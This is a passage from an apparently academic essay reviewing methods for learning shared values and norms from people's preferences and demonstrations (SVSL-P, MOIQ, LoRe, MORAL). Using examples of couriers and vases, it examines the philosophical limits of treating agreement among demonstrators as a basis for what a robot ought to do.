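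SVSL reproduced more than nine in ten of the firefighters' preferences, but its policies totalled about −40 points, a shortfall of 46.7, in a building where a good policy earns about 5 to 7. The fixed comparisons left out many situations a robot gets into while learning, so the learned rewards could be badly wrong there. AIRL rewards had a similar weakness when Peschl and colleagues trained new policies on them. SVSL-P avoids most of this problem by collecting preferences about the robot's own recordings.

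The method requires many such questions, though. The settings in the supplement to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* imply 400 rounds of questions in the firefighter test, with 11 people judging 300 pairs in each round. That makes about 1.3 million judgements, whereas MORAL needed 25 answers from one simulated person. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

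The averages can also hide a person whom the method represents badly. With 15 people, the program could reach a representativeness of 96.8 per cent while getting almost half of one person's preferences wrong, if it got everybody else's right. In the car test it merged 14 sets of weights into four to six groups, so some people had to share weights that were not their own.

Finding the right weights does not guarantee the best behaviour either. In the firefighter test, only 47.1 per cent of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal under the true rewards, although most of the others came close. In some runs, two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

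### Agreement on what a value means

The researchers assumed near-consensus on what values mean rather than discovering it, and in the simulations everybody judged professionalism by the same hidden reward. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, which introduced SVSL. They cite sociologists such as Émile Durkheim, who described how societies pass on their values through socialisation. On this view, people grow up surrounded by the same values and then decide which to endorse. They also applied the method to real data about rail journeys, where each choice is a single decision and there is no robot to train.

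The assumption is plausible for some values and doubtful for others. People probably agree on which of two car journeys was bumpier. But the courier who hands over parcels in person and her colleague who leaves them at the door would disagree about which delivery was more courteous, even though both care about courtesy. SVSL-P has only one reward for courtesy, so it cannot represent both meanings.

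In that case, pooling causes the same problem for the meanings of the values. SVSL-P fits each value's reward to everybody's answers with the Bradley-Terry model, so if people disagree about what courtesy means, the shared meaning will be roughly a Borda count of their views. A designer could at least detect the problem from low coherence, because the program would fail to reproduce many answers about courtesy. The designer could then split the value in two, for example into "personal contact" and "leaving people in peace", and let the couriers disagree about the weights instead.

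Even groups that really agree on what values mean can disagree on norms. In one run of the firefighter test, SVSL-P found a group with a weight of 1.000 on professionalism and 0.000 on proximity, and another with 0.002 and 0.998. Both groups agree on which actions save lives at all costs, but the first gives this almost no weight. The shared rewards give the groups common terms for stating their disagreement.

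The only evaluative assumption in this vocabulary is that no value is bad, since the weights cannot be negative. That can be enough for a shared prohibition. If breaking a vase scores below walking around it on every value, every group prefers walking around it. But if breaking the vase scores worse only on respect for property, a group that puts almost no weight on that value has almost no objection.

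Weights are also hard to learn if the values usually favour the same choice. If the fastest route is nearly always the most comfortable, a driver's choices reveal little about which she cares about. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. They use a simulated road network based on Shanghai and learn weights for individual agents instead of groups.

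A separate policy for each group suits a personal assistant better than a robot on a shared pavement. The robot may deliver to a resident who cares mainly about speed, but it passes other people's vases on the way, so somebody still has to decide whose weights it should follow. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), whose clustering method SVSL adapted, also find groups but train one policy for all of them.

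### Consensus as a penalty

In *Learning From Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for shared rewards in demonstrations instead of answers. Their program, MOIQ, learns a list of rewards for each expert, with one entry per objective, and penalises differences between the lists to encourage what they call "reward consensus". The experts can still prioritise the objectives differently. If a demonstration comes without a note of its expert's priorities, a second network predicts them. Yang and colleagues report that MOIQ approached expert-level performance when it had all the notes, and remained competitive when few were available or many were wrong.

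Here "consensus" again means a common set of rewards that people weigh differently. The program pushes the rewards towards this consensus rather than finding it in the demonstrations. Suppose that, judging from the recordings alone, the penalty for breaking a vase is 4 points for the helper and 0 for the cleaner. If a program adds the squared difference between the two penalties to the squared errors of its estimates and minimises the total, it arrives at about 2.7 and 1.3. The cleaner now appears to care about vases, although nothing in the cleaner's recordings indicates this.

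Penalising differences between the experts' rewards is more useful where behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Reward shaping, for example, can move one expert's penalty for breaking a vase to an earlier paving stone without changing any prediction. A program that prefers similar rewards would put both experts' penalties in the same place, which makes their agreement easier to see. This preference is misleading only if it overrides evidence that the experts differ.

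*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* uses the distance between rewards to space out policies between two experts rather than to bring the experts together. It then combines these policies into one model, and the user specifies which expert's behaviour the model should resemble more.

### A new person with only a few answers

SVSL-P avoids learning a profile for every user, but according to its paper, it needs more data when a new person arrives. Other methods learn from many people first so that they need only a few examples from each new person.

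Early versions of this idea dealt with new tasks rather than new people. In 2018, Gleave and Habryka fitted rewards for several tasks together, with a penalty for how far each reward was from their average. In a simple grid, their method needed only one demonstration of a new task, while ordinary IRL needed hundreds. They found serious limitations when they tried to extend it to simulated robots. A year later, Xu and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains a program to learn quickly later. They looked for a starting point from which ordinary IRL could reach a good reward after only a few demonstrations, and described this starting point as a prior.

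Averaging earlier demonstrators' rewards passes on whatever they have in common to a new demonstrator. Suppose nine couriers' rewards all contain a penalty of about 5 for breaking a vase, and the only recording of a tenth courier comes from a street without vases. A program that keeps her reward close to the average will give her a penalty of about 5 too. This is sensible if the penalty reflects a norm, but the program would also give her any habit that the nine share.

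A meta-learned starting point is even harder to interpret as a norm, because training selects it for how well it adapts, not for what people agree on. New demonstrations can change any part of it, including a prohibition that everybody shared. MORAL instead keeps the experts' rewards fixed while a person adjusts the weights on them.

### Shared components in language models

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, also keep the learned rewards fixed and adjust only the weights for each new person. Their program predicts which of two answers from a language model a person will prefer. It gives an answer y to a prompt x the score

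w₁ · R₁(x, y) + w₂ · R₂(x, y) + … + w_B · R_B(x, y)

Everyone shares the same B component rewards, R₁ to R_B, but each person has their own weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Unlike the values in SVSL-P, the components have no names. The program learns the components and weights together from the comparisons of an initial group of people, choosing the components that best predict their choices. For a new person, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the B weights.

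To keep the components simple, Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model that turns each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each component is a weighted sum of those numbers. The table compares how often LoRe and a single pooled reward that uses the same 4,096 numbers correctly predicted new people's choices. Guessing would be right half the time.

| People | Comparisons from each new person | Pooled reward | LoRe |
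|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, less diverse | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Raters of summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Participants in PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated people suited the method particularly well. Bose and colleagues created each one by mixing ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. In the very diverse population, nearly everyone followed just one of the ten models. Nine answers can in principle distinguish 512 types of people, so they were more than enough to tell ten types apart.

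Real people were harder to predict. For the Reddit summaries, 50 comparisons from each new rater improved the prediction by only 2.4 percentage points, and there were just 20 new raters. The result for PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries, is more impressive. Bose and colleagues divided 1,286 participants into halves, one for learning the components and one for testing. LoRe was as accurate for the test half as for the half it had learned from.

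A gain of ten percentage points from about four comparisons is surprising. If LoRe gave everybody the same weights, it would be a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, just like the pooled reward. The gain must therefore come from the individual weights or from some difference in how the two programs were trained. Testing a version of LoRe with identical weights for everybody would separate these explanations, but Bose and colleagues do not include one in their comparison.

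The LoRe paper compares its method with two other ways of personalising rewards, PAL and VPL. PAL describes each person as a mixture of typical people and scores answers by how close they come to that mixture. On PRISM, its accuracy was 70.8 per cent for the original participants, almost as high as LoRe's, but only 59.0 per cent for new ones. VPL uses a neural network to turn a person's comparisons into a profile, and its accuracy fell from 64.6 per cent for the original participants to 58.2 per cent for new ones. Both did worse than the pooled reward for new people, so a program that predicts its original users' choices well may still predict new users' choices poorly.

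All these figures concern choices between existing answers, so they do not show whether people would like the answers a language model writes after training on their personal reward.

### Where a norm could be hiding

LoRe has no separate component for what everybody agrees on, but it can still preserve agreement, as the shared penalty for broken vases was preserved in Delivery. If every component gives an insulting answer the lowest score, people with different weights may disagree about brief and detailed answers, but nobody's weights can rank the insulting answer first. To find such cases, one could look for pairs of answers that all the components rank in the same order.

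Many of these cases would have little to do with norms. The components would probably also agree that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one, and perhaps that a long answer is better than a short one if most of the original users liked long answers. The search would produce candidates, much as the recordings of the two Delivery experts did, and a person would still have to decide which were norms.

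The agreement also applies to people who took no part in it, and, as in MORAL, no comparisons from a new user can overturn it. A new user from a community missing from the original group might have good reasons to prefer an answer that all the components rank lower, but the program would treat those choices as mistakes.

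## What agreement among demonstrators can and cannot settle

Suppose a hundred couriers all walk around the vases on the pavement. We need two inferences to conclude that a delivery robot should do the same, and either can be wrong. We first infer from the couriers' behaviour that they value unbroken vases, and then infer from their values how a robot ought to behave.

### Encoding values and choosing them

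*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates two parts of the problem. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to encode and who has the right to decide. Solving the first would leave the second open, because a perfect version of MORAL would learn the norms of two burglars as readily as those of two careful couriers.

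Peschl accepts this distinction in his thesis, but also expects that robots compatible with many different values can ease the normative problem "to a great extent". In the later paper, Peschl and colleagues say only that such methods "could potentially alleviate" it.

This hope is close to what Gabriel calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He doubts this, because the way we build a system may limit the values we can give it. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to encode, because a right is a claim that a larger total doesn't override. In MORAL, as we saw, enough deliveries can outweigh a vase. Choosing a weighted sum is therefore already a choice about values.

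Gabriel also distinguishes two aims. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, and the maximalist aim is to find the best scheme. A normative prior fits the minimalist aim because the couriers' agreement only has to rule out conduct that is bad enough, not identify the best way to live. But even this modest use depends on both steps.

### Other reasons why everybody avoids something

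People avoid many things simply because doing them would bring no benefit, as in the examples of the churchyard and the unused stove. But even when people avoid an act that would have benefited them, a norm is not the only possible explanation.

When no demonstrator takes an action, it may be because none of them could. No courier in the recordings lifts a parked car, although some might if they were able to. A stronger robot that inferred a norm against lifting cars would leave a person trapped under the wheels.

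People may also share a bias. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An observer who assumed these people chose sensibly would conclude that the digits mattered to them. Observing more people would not correct the mistake, because the bias is systematic. Similarly, if all couriers overestimate how often dogs bite, a robot will learn from them to avoid safe gardens.

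Finally, the agreement may come from the choice of demonstrators. If a different random half of the population avoids each of 100 harmless acts, two people picked at random will both avoid about 25 of them. Ten people will all avoid only about 0.1 on average, so adding demonstrators removes most coincidences. But it doesn't help if the demonstrators share a background. For example, a hundred couriers may all keep left because their company trained them to.

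The experts in Delivery agreed because Peschl had built the agreement in, so the experiment cannot show whether real couriers have one.

A learner can distinguish these explanations from a norm only by comparing demonstrators who differ in the suspected cause. A courier who knows dogs well can show whether the others avoid gardens because they fear dogs, and a courier from another company can show whether keeping left is just part of the first company's training.

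### Any behaviour fits any values

Many rewards can explain the behaviour of a person who acts sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper problem, which arises because people don't always act sensibly. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting actions.

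The table lists four explanations for a courier who always walks around vases.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Unbroken vases | She does what serves her wants best |
| Broken vases | She does what serves her wants worst |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| To take exactly the steps she takes | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

All four predict the same steps on every street, so neither more recordings nor more couriers can eliminate any of them. Even if a hundred couriers walk around vases, they could all want to break them and always choose actions that work against that goal.

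Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The program for the second row is hardly longer than the program for the first, because it only has to reverse the reward and the planner. The last two rows are close to the shortest explanations possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the courier's behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing else.

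The explanation most of us would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe the courier's biases in detail. For example, it must specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part of the argument as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

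The uncertainty also leaves a robot without a safe choice. Suppose it can spare a vase or break it, and the outcome the courier wants is worth 1 point and the other −1. If the robot spares the vase and she wanted it broken, it loses 2 points compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average whatever she wanted. No strategy can guarantee an average loss below 1 point, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same bound.

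Nobody seriously thinks the courier wants broken vases, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people rule that out. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often match. Since behaviour alone can't produce these judgements, people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, called normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a few simple ones could work out the rest from data.

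The maximum-entropy model already makes an assumption of this kind, that people do better things more often. This assumption rules out the couriers who want broken vases and those who want nothing, but not the last row. AIRL can end up close to that row, because a reward that depends on both state and action is highest for whatever the expert usually does. Armstrong and Mindermann also think the assumption is too strong, since it doesn't allow for systematic mistakes.

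So it is still possible to learn from demonstrators, but somebody has to supply assumptions that the recordings can't test. Supplying them is reasonable among people who understand each other well, but less so across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. Observers from two countries could therefore watch the same hundred couriers and infer different lists of shared values.

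### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Even if two couriers want the same thing, their reasons may be incompatible. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) criticises the principle that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He calls agreement "spurious" if people share a preference but not the reasons for it, and argues that anybody deciding on their behalf need not follow such agreement.

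For example, two couriers both walk around a lawn. Crossing it would save each of them time worth 2 points. The first courier would lose 3 points if she trampled fresh seedlings. The second doesn't care about seedlings but would lose 3 points if he met the owner's dog, which is outside only when nothing is growing. The table shows what crossing is worth to each of them.

| | Seedlings on the lawn | No seedlings |
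|---|---|---|
| First courier | −1 | 2 |
| Second courier | 2 | −1 |

The first courier is 90 per cent sure that there are seedlings, and the second is 90 per cent sure that there are none. Each expects to lose 0.7 points by crossing the lawn, so both take the long way round. If the owner puts up a sign saying that the lawn is freshly sown, the second courier will start to cross, and if the sign says that nothing is growing, the first will. If both had thought the two cases equally likely, each would have expected to gain half a point by crossing, and both would have crossed from the start.

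The couriers agree only because they disagree about the facts. A robot that learned from both of them to stay off the lawn would still avoid it after the sign went up, even though the couriers would no longer agree. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example of spurious unanimity, in which two countries agree to go to war because each is confident it will win.

Mongin's objection applies even if each courier has a good reason, given his or her beliefs, because the problem comes from the combination. Peschl rules out this example by assuming that the experts share beliefs about their surroundings. Recordings of real couriers don't contain their beliefs, so somebody would have to ask the couriers for their reasons or watch what they do when the facts become known.

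Mongin also argues that preferences have little authority on their own. Everybody may want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade, or simply because they like bridges, and sharing a taste doesn't make it a reason for public spending.

### From what people value to what a robot ought to do

Now suppose all the couriers want the vases left whole, for the same reason, and they are right about the facts. This still only describes the couriers. "The robot ought to leave vases whole" is a prescription, and the philosopher David Hume argued that no prescription follows from descriptions alone. Gabriel applies this to learning from behaviour, arguing that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken.

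Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, with the person's reward as the "ought". But what a courier wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour can't reveal it without further assumptions. Whether a robot should respect her wishes is a separate question, which we would still have to answer if we knew exactly what she wanted.

Agreement can still matter despite Hume's point, because the argument becomes valid if we add a premise such as "robots ought to respect what all the demonstrators value". But that premise is hard to justify.

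### Agreement as a fair basis for rules

One justification comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live because evidence and argument alone are unlikely to persuade them all. Even someone who had discovered the true morality would then have to impose it on others to build it into machines. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can all accept as fair. They only have to agree on rules for one area, such as what robots may do on a public pavement, and each can accept the rules for their own religious or philosophical reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

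Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because these rights have helped prevent harm.

A normative prior is also an overlap between people who otherwise disagree, but only in their behaviour. Gabriel requires more than shared behaviour. The search for principles has to include people from different cultures, the principles must give concrete guidance in a range of situations, and people must still endorse them after seeing them in practice. The couriers did not endorse their detours as rules for a robot, since nobody told them the detours would be used that way. A courier might well want a robot to follow stricter or looser rules than she does.

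An owner could partly make up for this by describing the learned norms to couriers and residents, asking whether each would be acceptable as a rule for robots, and asking again once the robot had worked in their streets for a few months. MORAL already includes questions, but only one person answers them, and the answers affect only the weights.

Written principles tend to have the opposite weakness to the couriers' recordings, which contain agreed behaviour without endorsement. People endorse the principles without agreeing on how to act on them. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI guidelines. They found that the guidelines converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differ substantially in how they interpret these principles and would put them into practice. For example, two people can both want AI to be fair, although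 one thinks fairness concerns only the procedure and the other thinks it also concerns who ends up better off.

### Agreement without shared principles

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, while leaving fundamental principles aside. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers such agreement on particular cases an important source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect.

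In his lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996), Sunstein uses the idea to explain how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. He also suggests that such agreements are common outside the law, for instance in democratic discussion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds that people can agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it means in particular cases. The guidelines for AI resemble these abstract formulas, and demonstrations resemble agreements on particular cases.

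Sunstein thus praises a kind of agreement that Mongin distrusts. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The couriers at the lawn disagree about a fact, so one of them is wrong, and a sign can end their agreement. If one courier spares vases out of respect for property and another because her religion forbids waste, no sign will prove either of them wrong. This would not fully satisfy Mongin, who argues that spurious unanimity can also occur when everybody knows the facts.

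The legal agreements also include a narrow explanation, which the recordings lack. Suppose the couriers say that they walk around the vases because "they belong to somebody". The owner can then extend the rule by analogy to bicycles, and exclude a cracked vase that somebody has thrown away. Without an explanation, the rule might cover vases, pottery, fragile things or everything on the pavement. The robot has to generalise somehow, and it may choose a rule that none of the couriers would accept.

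### Agreement as evidence

A more modest justification is that people who agree may well be right. This assumes that moral questions have right answers, but not that people always find them. Suppose an act is as likely to be wrong as not, and each of five people judges such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If all five independently call it wrong, the odds that it is wrong are

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

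or about 98.6 per cent. If the five people just repeat what they all read in the same book, their agreement counts as one opinion and the probability is only 70 per cent. And if a common prejudice means that each is right only 40 per cent of the time, five independent votes lower the probability to about 12 per cent.

Agreement is therefore good evidence only if people judge independently and are right more often than not. The recordings can't establish either condition. Nobody can check the couriers' moral accuracy against an independent measurement. Delphi's critics made the same objection by contrasting moral judgements with guesses about the weight of an ox, which can be measured. The couriers also didn't give verdicts, so their avoidance supports a moral conclusion only to the extent that it reflects a judgement rather than convenience.

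This justification is still easier for a normative prior to use than the others, because it requires neither a discussion nor a vote. But a robot that treated the couriers' agreement as evidence would have to be able to revise its norms in light of better evidence, which MORAL's fixed rewards don't allow.

### Unjust agreements and missing people

Suppose the couriers all take a detour around a street where a despised minority lives. The detour takes them longer, so under the rule about tempting acts, it would count as strong evidence of a norm. That conclusion would be correct, but the norm they share is unjust, and better inference would only make the robot learn it faster.

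Gabriel argues that AI may need built-in limits against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. Adding demonstrators from other places could help, because a local prejudice drops out of the norms they all share as soon as some of them don't hold it. This fails if the prejudice is common everywhere. An owner could instead give human rights priority over anything the robot learns. This seems sensible, but the most important norms would then come from outside the demonstrations.

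Including more demonstrators also shrinks the overlap, the set of things they all avoid. If 95 per cent of a population respects a norm, ten randomly chosen demonstrators will all respect it about 60 per cent of the time, but a hundred will do so only 0.6 per cent of the time. A program could instead learn what most demonstrators avoid, but it would then miss the norms of small groups. Suppose one resident in twenty considers a certain tree sacred and thinks nobody should lean anything against it. Two randomly chosen demonstrators will both belong to this group only once in 400 draws, so the overlap will almost never include the norm.

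MORAL partly addresses this because it keeps norms that the experts don't all share. If one demonstrator comes from the group, her learned reward can include the norm about the tree, and the person who tunes the robot can give that reward more weight. But someone has to invite her to demonstrate, and the tuner has to care enough to increase the weight.

Peschl suggests extending the method to large unlabelled collections of behaviour, which he expects to overlap considerably. It would then be harder to notice who is missing. The guidelines for AI illustrate this risk even though their writers are named. Private industry wrote the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

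### Inaction and reform

Prohibitions are often the easiest norms to agree on, but they don't give anybody a reason to act. A robot can obey a rule against breaking vases by never leaving the depot. Gabriel describes the same trade-off between agreement and guidance for human rights. People widely support rights against harm, but these leave many decisions open. Rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have less support.

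A prior that only limits how the robot pursues its job is enough for carrying parcels, because the task reward supplies the reason to act. It falls short when doing nothing would be wrong. If a passer-by collapsed on the pavement, most couriers would presumably stop. But if nobody collapsed during the recordings, the robot has learned no duty to help, and stopping would only delay its deliveries. Somebody has to demonstrate how to respond to such emergencies, as the expert in the burning warehouse did, or write the duty down.

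MORAL's resistance to hostile users also hinders reformers, since both groups want something the experts avoided. Suppose a new owner wants the robot to deliver to the street that the couriers shunned. Both learned rewards penalize going there. She can raise the weight on deliveries, but this also weakens the protection for vases, because the same rewards contain both the prejudice against that street and the care for other people's property.

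Many countries make their constitutions harder to change than ordinary laws, and owners could do something similar. One person could adjust the weights, while changing the prior would require new demonstrations and the consent of several groups. This would slow vandals and reformers equally, but reformers could still succeed. It would also require a prior whose parts people can inspect and replace separately, and the neural networks in MORAL don't have such parts.

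### Do values converge?

The reformer might hope that everybody would come to agree with her, given enough time and information. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies on such a hope. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people would end up with a single ethics under ideal conditions. One of their examples is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

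Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. They propose fitting AI systems to their context, letting communities customise them, continuing to adapt them, and dividing authority over them among several bodies.

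Peschl's method does not need the axiom, since it looks for overlap in what people do now and does not try to resolve their other disagreements. Leibo and colleagues still raise a problem for it. People often follow a rule without agreeing with it, because they accept the procedure behind it, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to following it. A society can work well on this basis, but a program that infers shared values from such behaviour will attribute to many people values they don't hold. One example is the courier who avoids breaking vases only for fear of being billed.

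They also doubt that people can reliably distinguish important rules from "silly" ones, since breaking either can bring the same punishment. They argue that people can't tell which of their principles other cultures might accept, either. If they are right, asking the couriers to separate their norms from their habits will help less than we might hope.

Leibo and colleagues cite as evidence disagreements that have survived education, information and time to think. But the axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has observed, so lasting disagreement in the real world counts against it without refuting it. They partly allow for this themselves, because they want researchers to study convergence empirically instead of assuming it.

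Another reply is that if a community's own norms were the only standard, nobody could criticise the couriers' detour around the minority's street. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say that plural societies rely on widely held rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, and that people can defend these as practical protections for living together rather than as timeless truths. But these protections look much like a small overlapping consensus, so even a patchwork seems to need some rules that hold in every patch.

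Gabriel adds a practical worry about leaving everything to local communities. AI may be a global technology that, like the internet, is hard to divide by country, and groups with different ideas of common decency can come into conflict when they meet. Leibo and colleagues would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation. But a robot that crosses from one neighbourhood into another can't wait for a ruling, so somebody has to decide beforehand which rules it will follow there.

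### Who picks the experts and who tunes the robot

A program can learn good conduct from an expert only if somebody can identify that expert. Gabriel asks who the moral expert is supposed to be, and whether the data should include everybody's behaviour or leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable. Whoever answers these questions must make a moral judgement before the program learns anything.

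Somebody also has to decide which shared patterns count as norms, how much weight each expert gets, and when to revise the prior. A vote would spread this power among more people, but the result can depend on the voting rule, as it did when cleaning beat helping in the Borda count. Gabriel adds that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that Kenneth Arrow and others have proved no method of combining them meets every reasonable requirement.

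Rawls's "veil of ignorance" could help with these choices. In this thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want safe AI, forbid acts that benefit nobody, and perhaps insist on some human control. Someone who might turn out to be the robot's owner, a courier or a resident who considers the tree sacred would have good reason not to let the owner alone pick the demonstrators.

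Real people don't choose behind a veil, but they do care how others reach decisions. Leibo and colleagues point out that people often accept a judge's ruling against them because they consider the process valid. Similarly, a resident who failed to protect her tree might accept the robot's rules if she had a say in choosing the demonstrators and could appeal. She has no such reason to accept them merely because two couriers chosen by a delivery company behaved alike.
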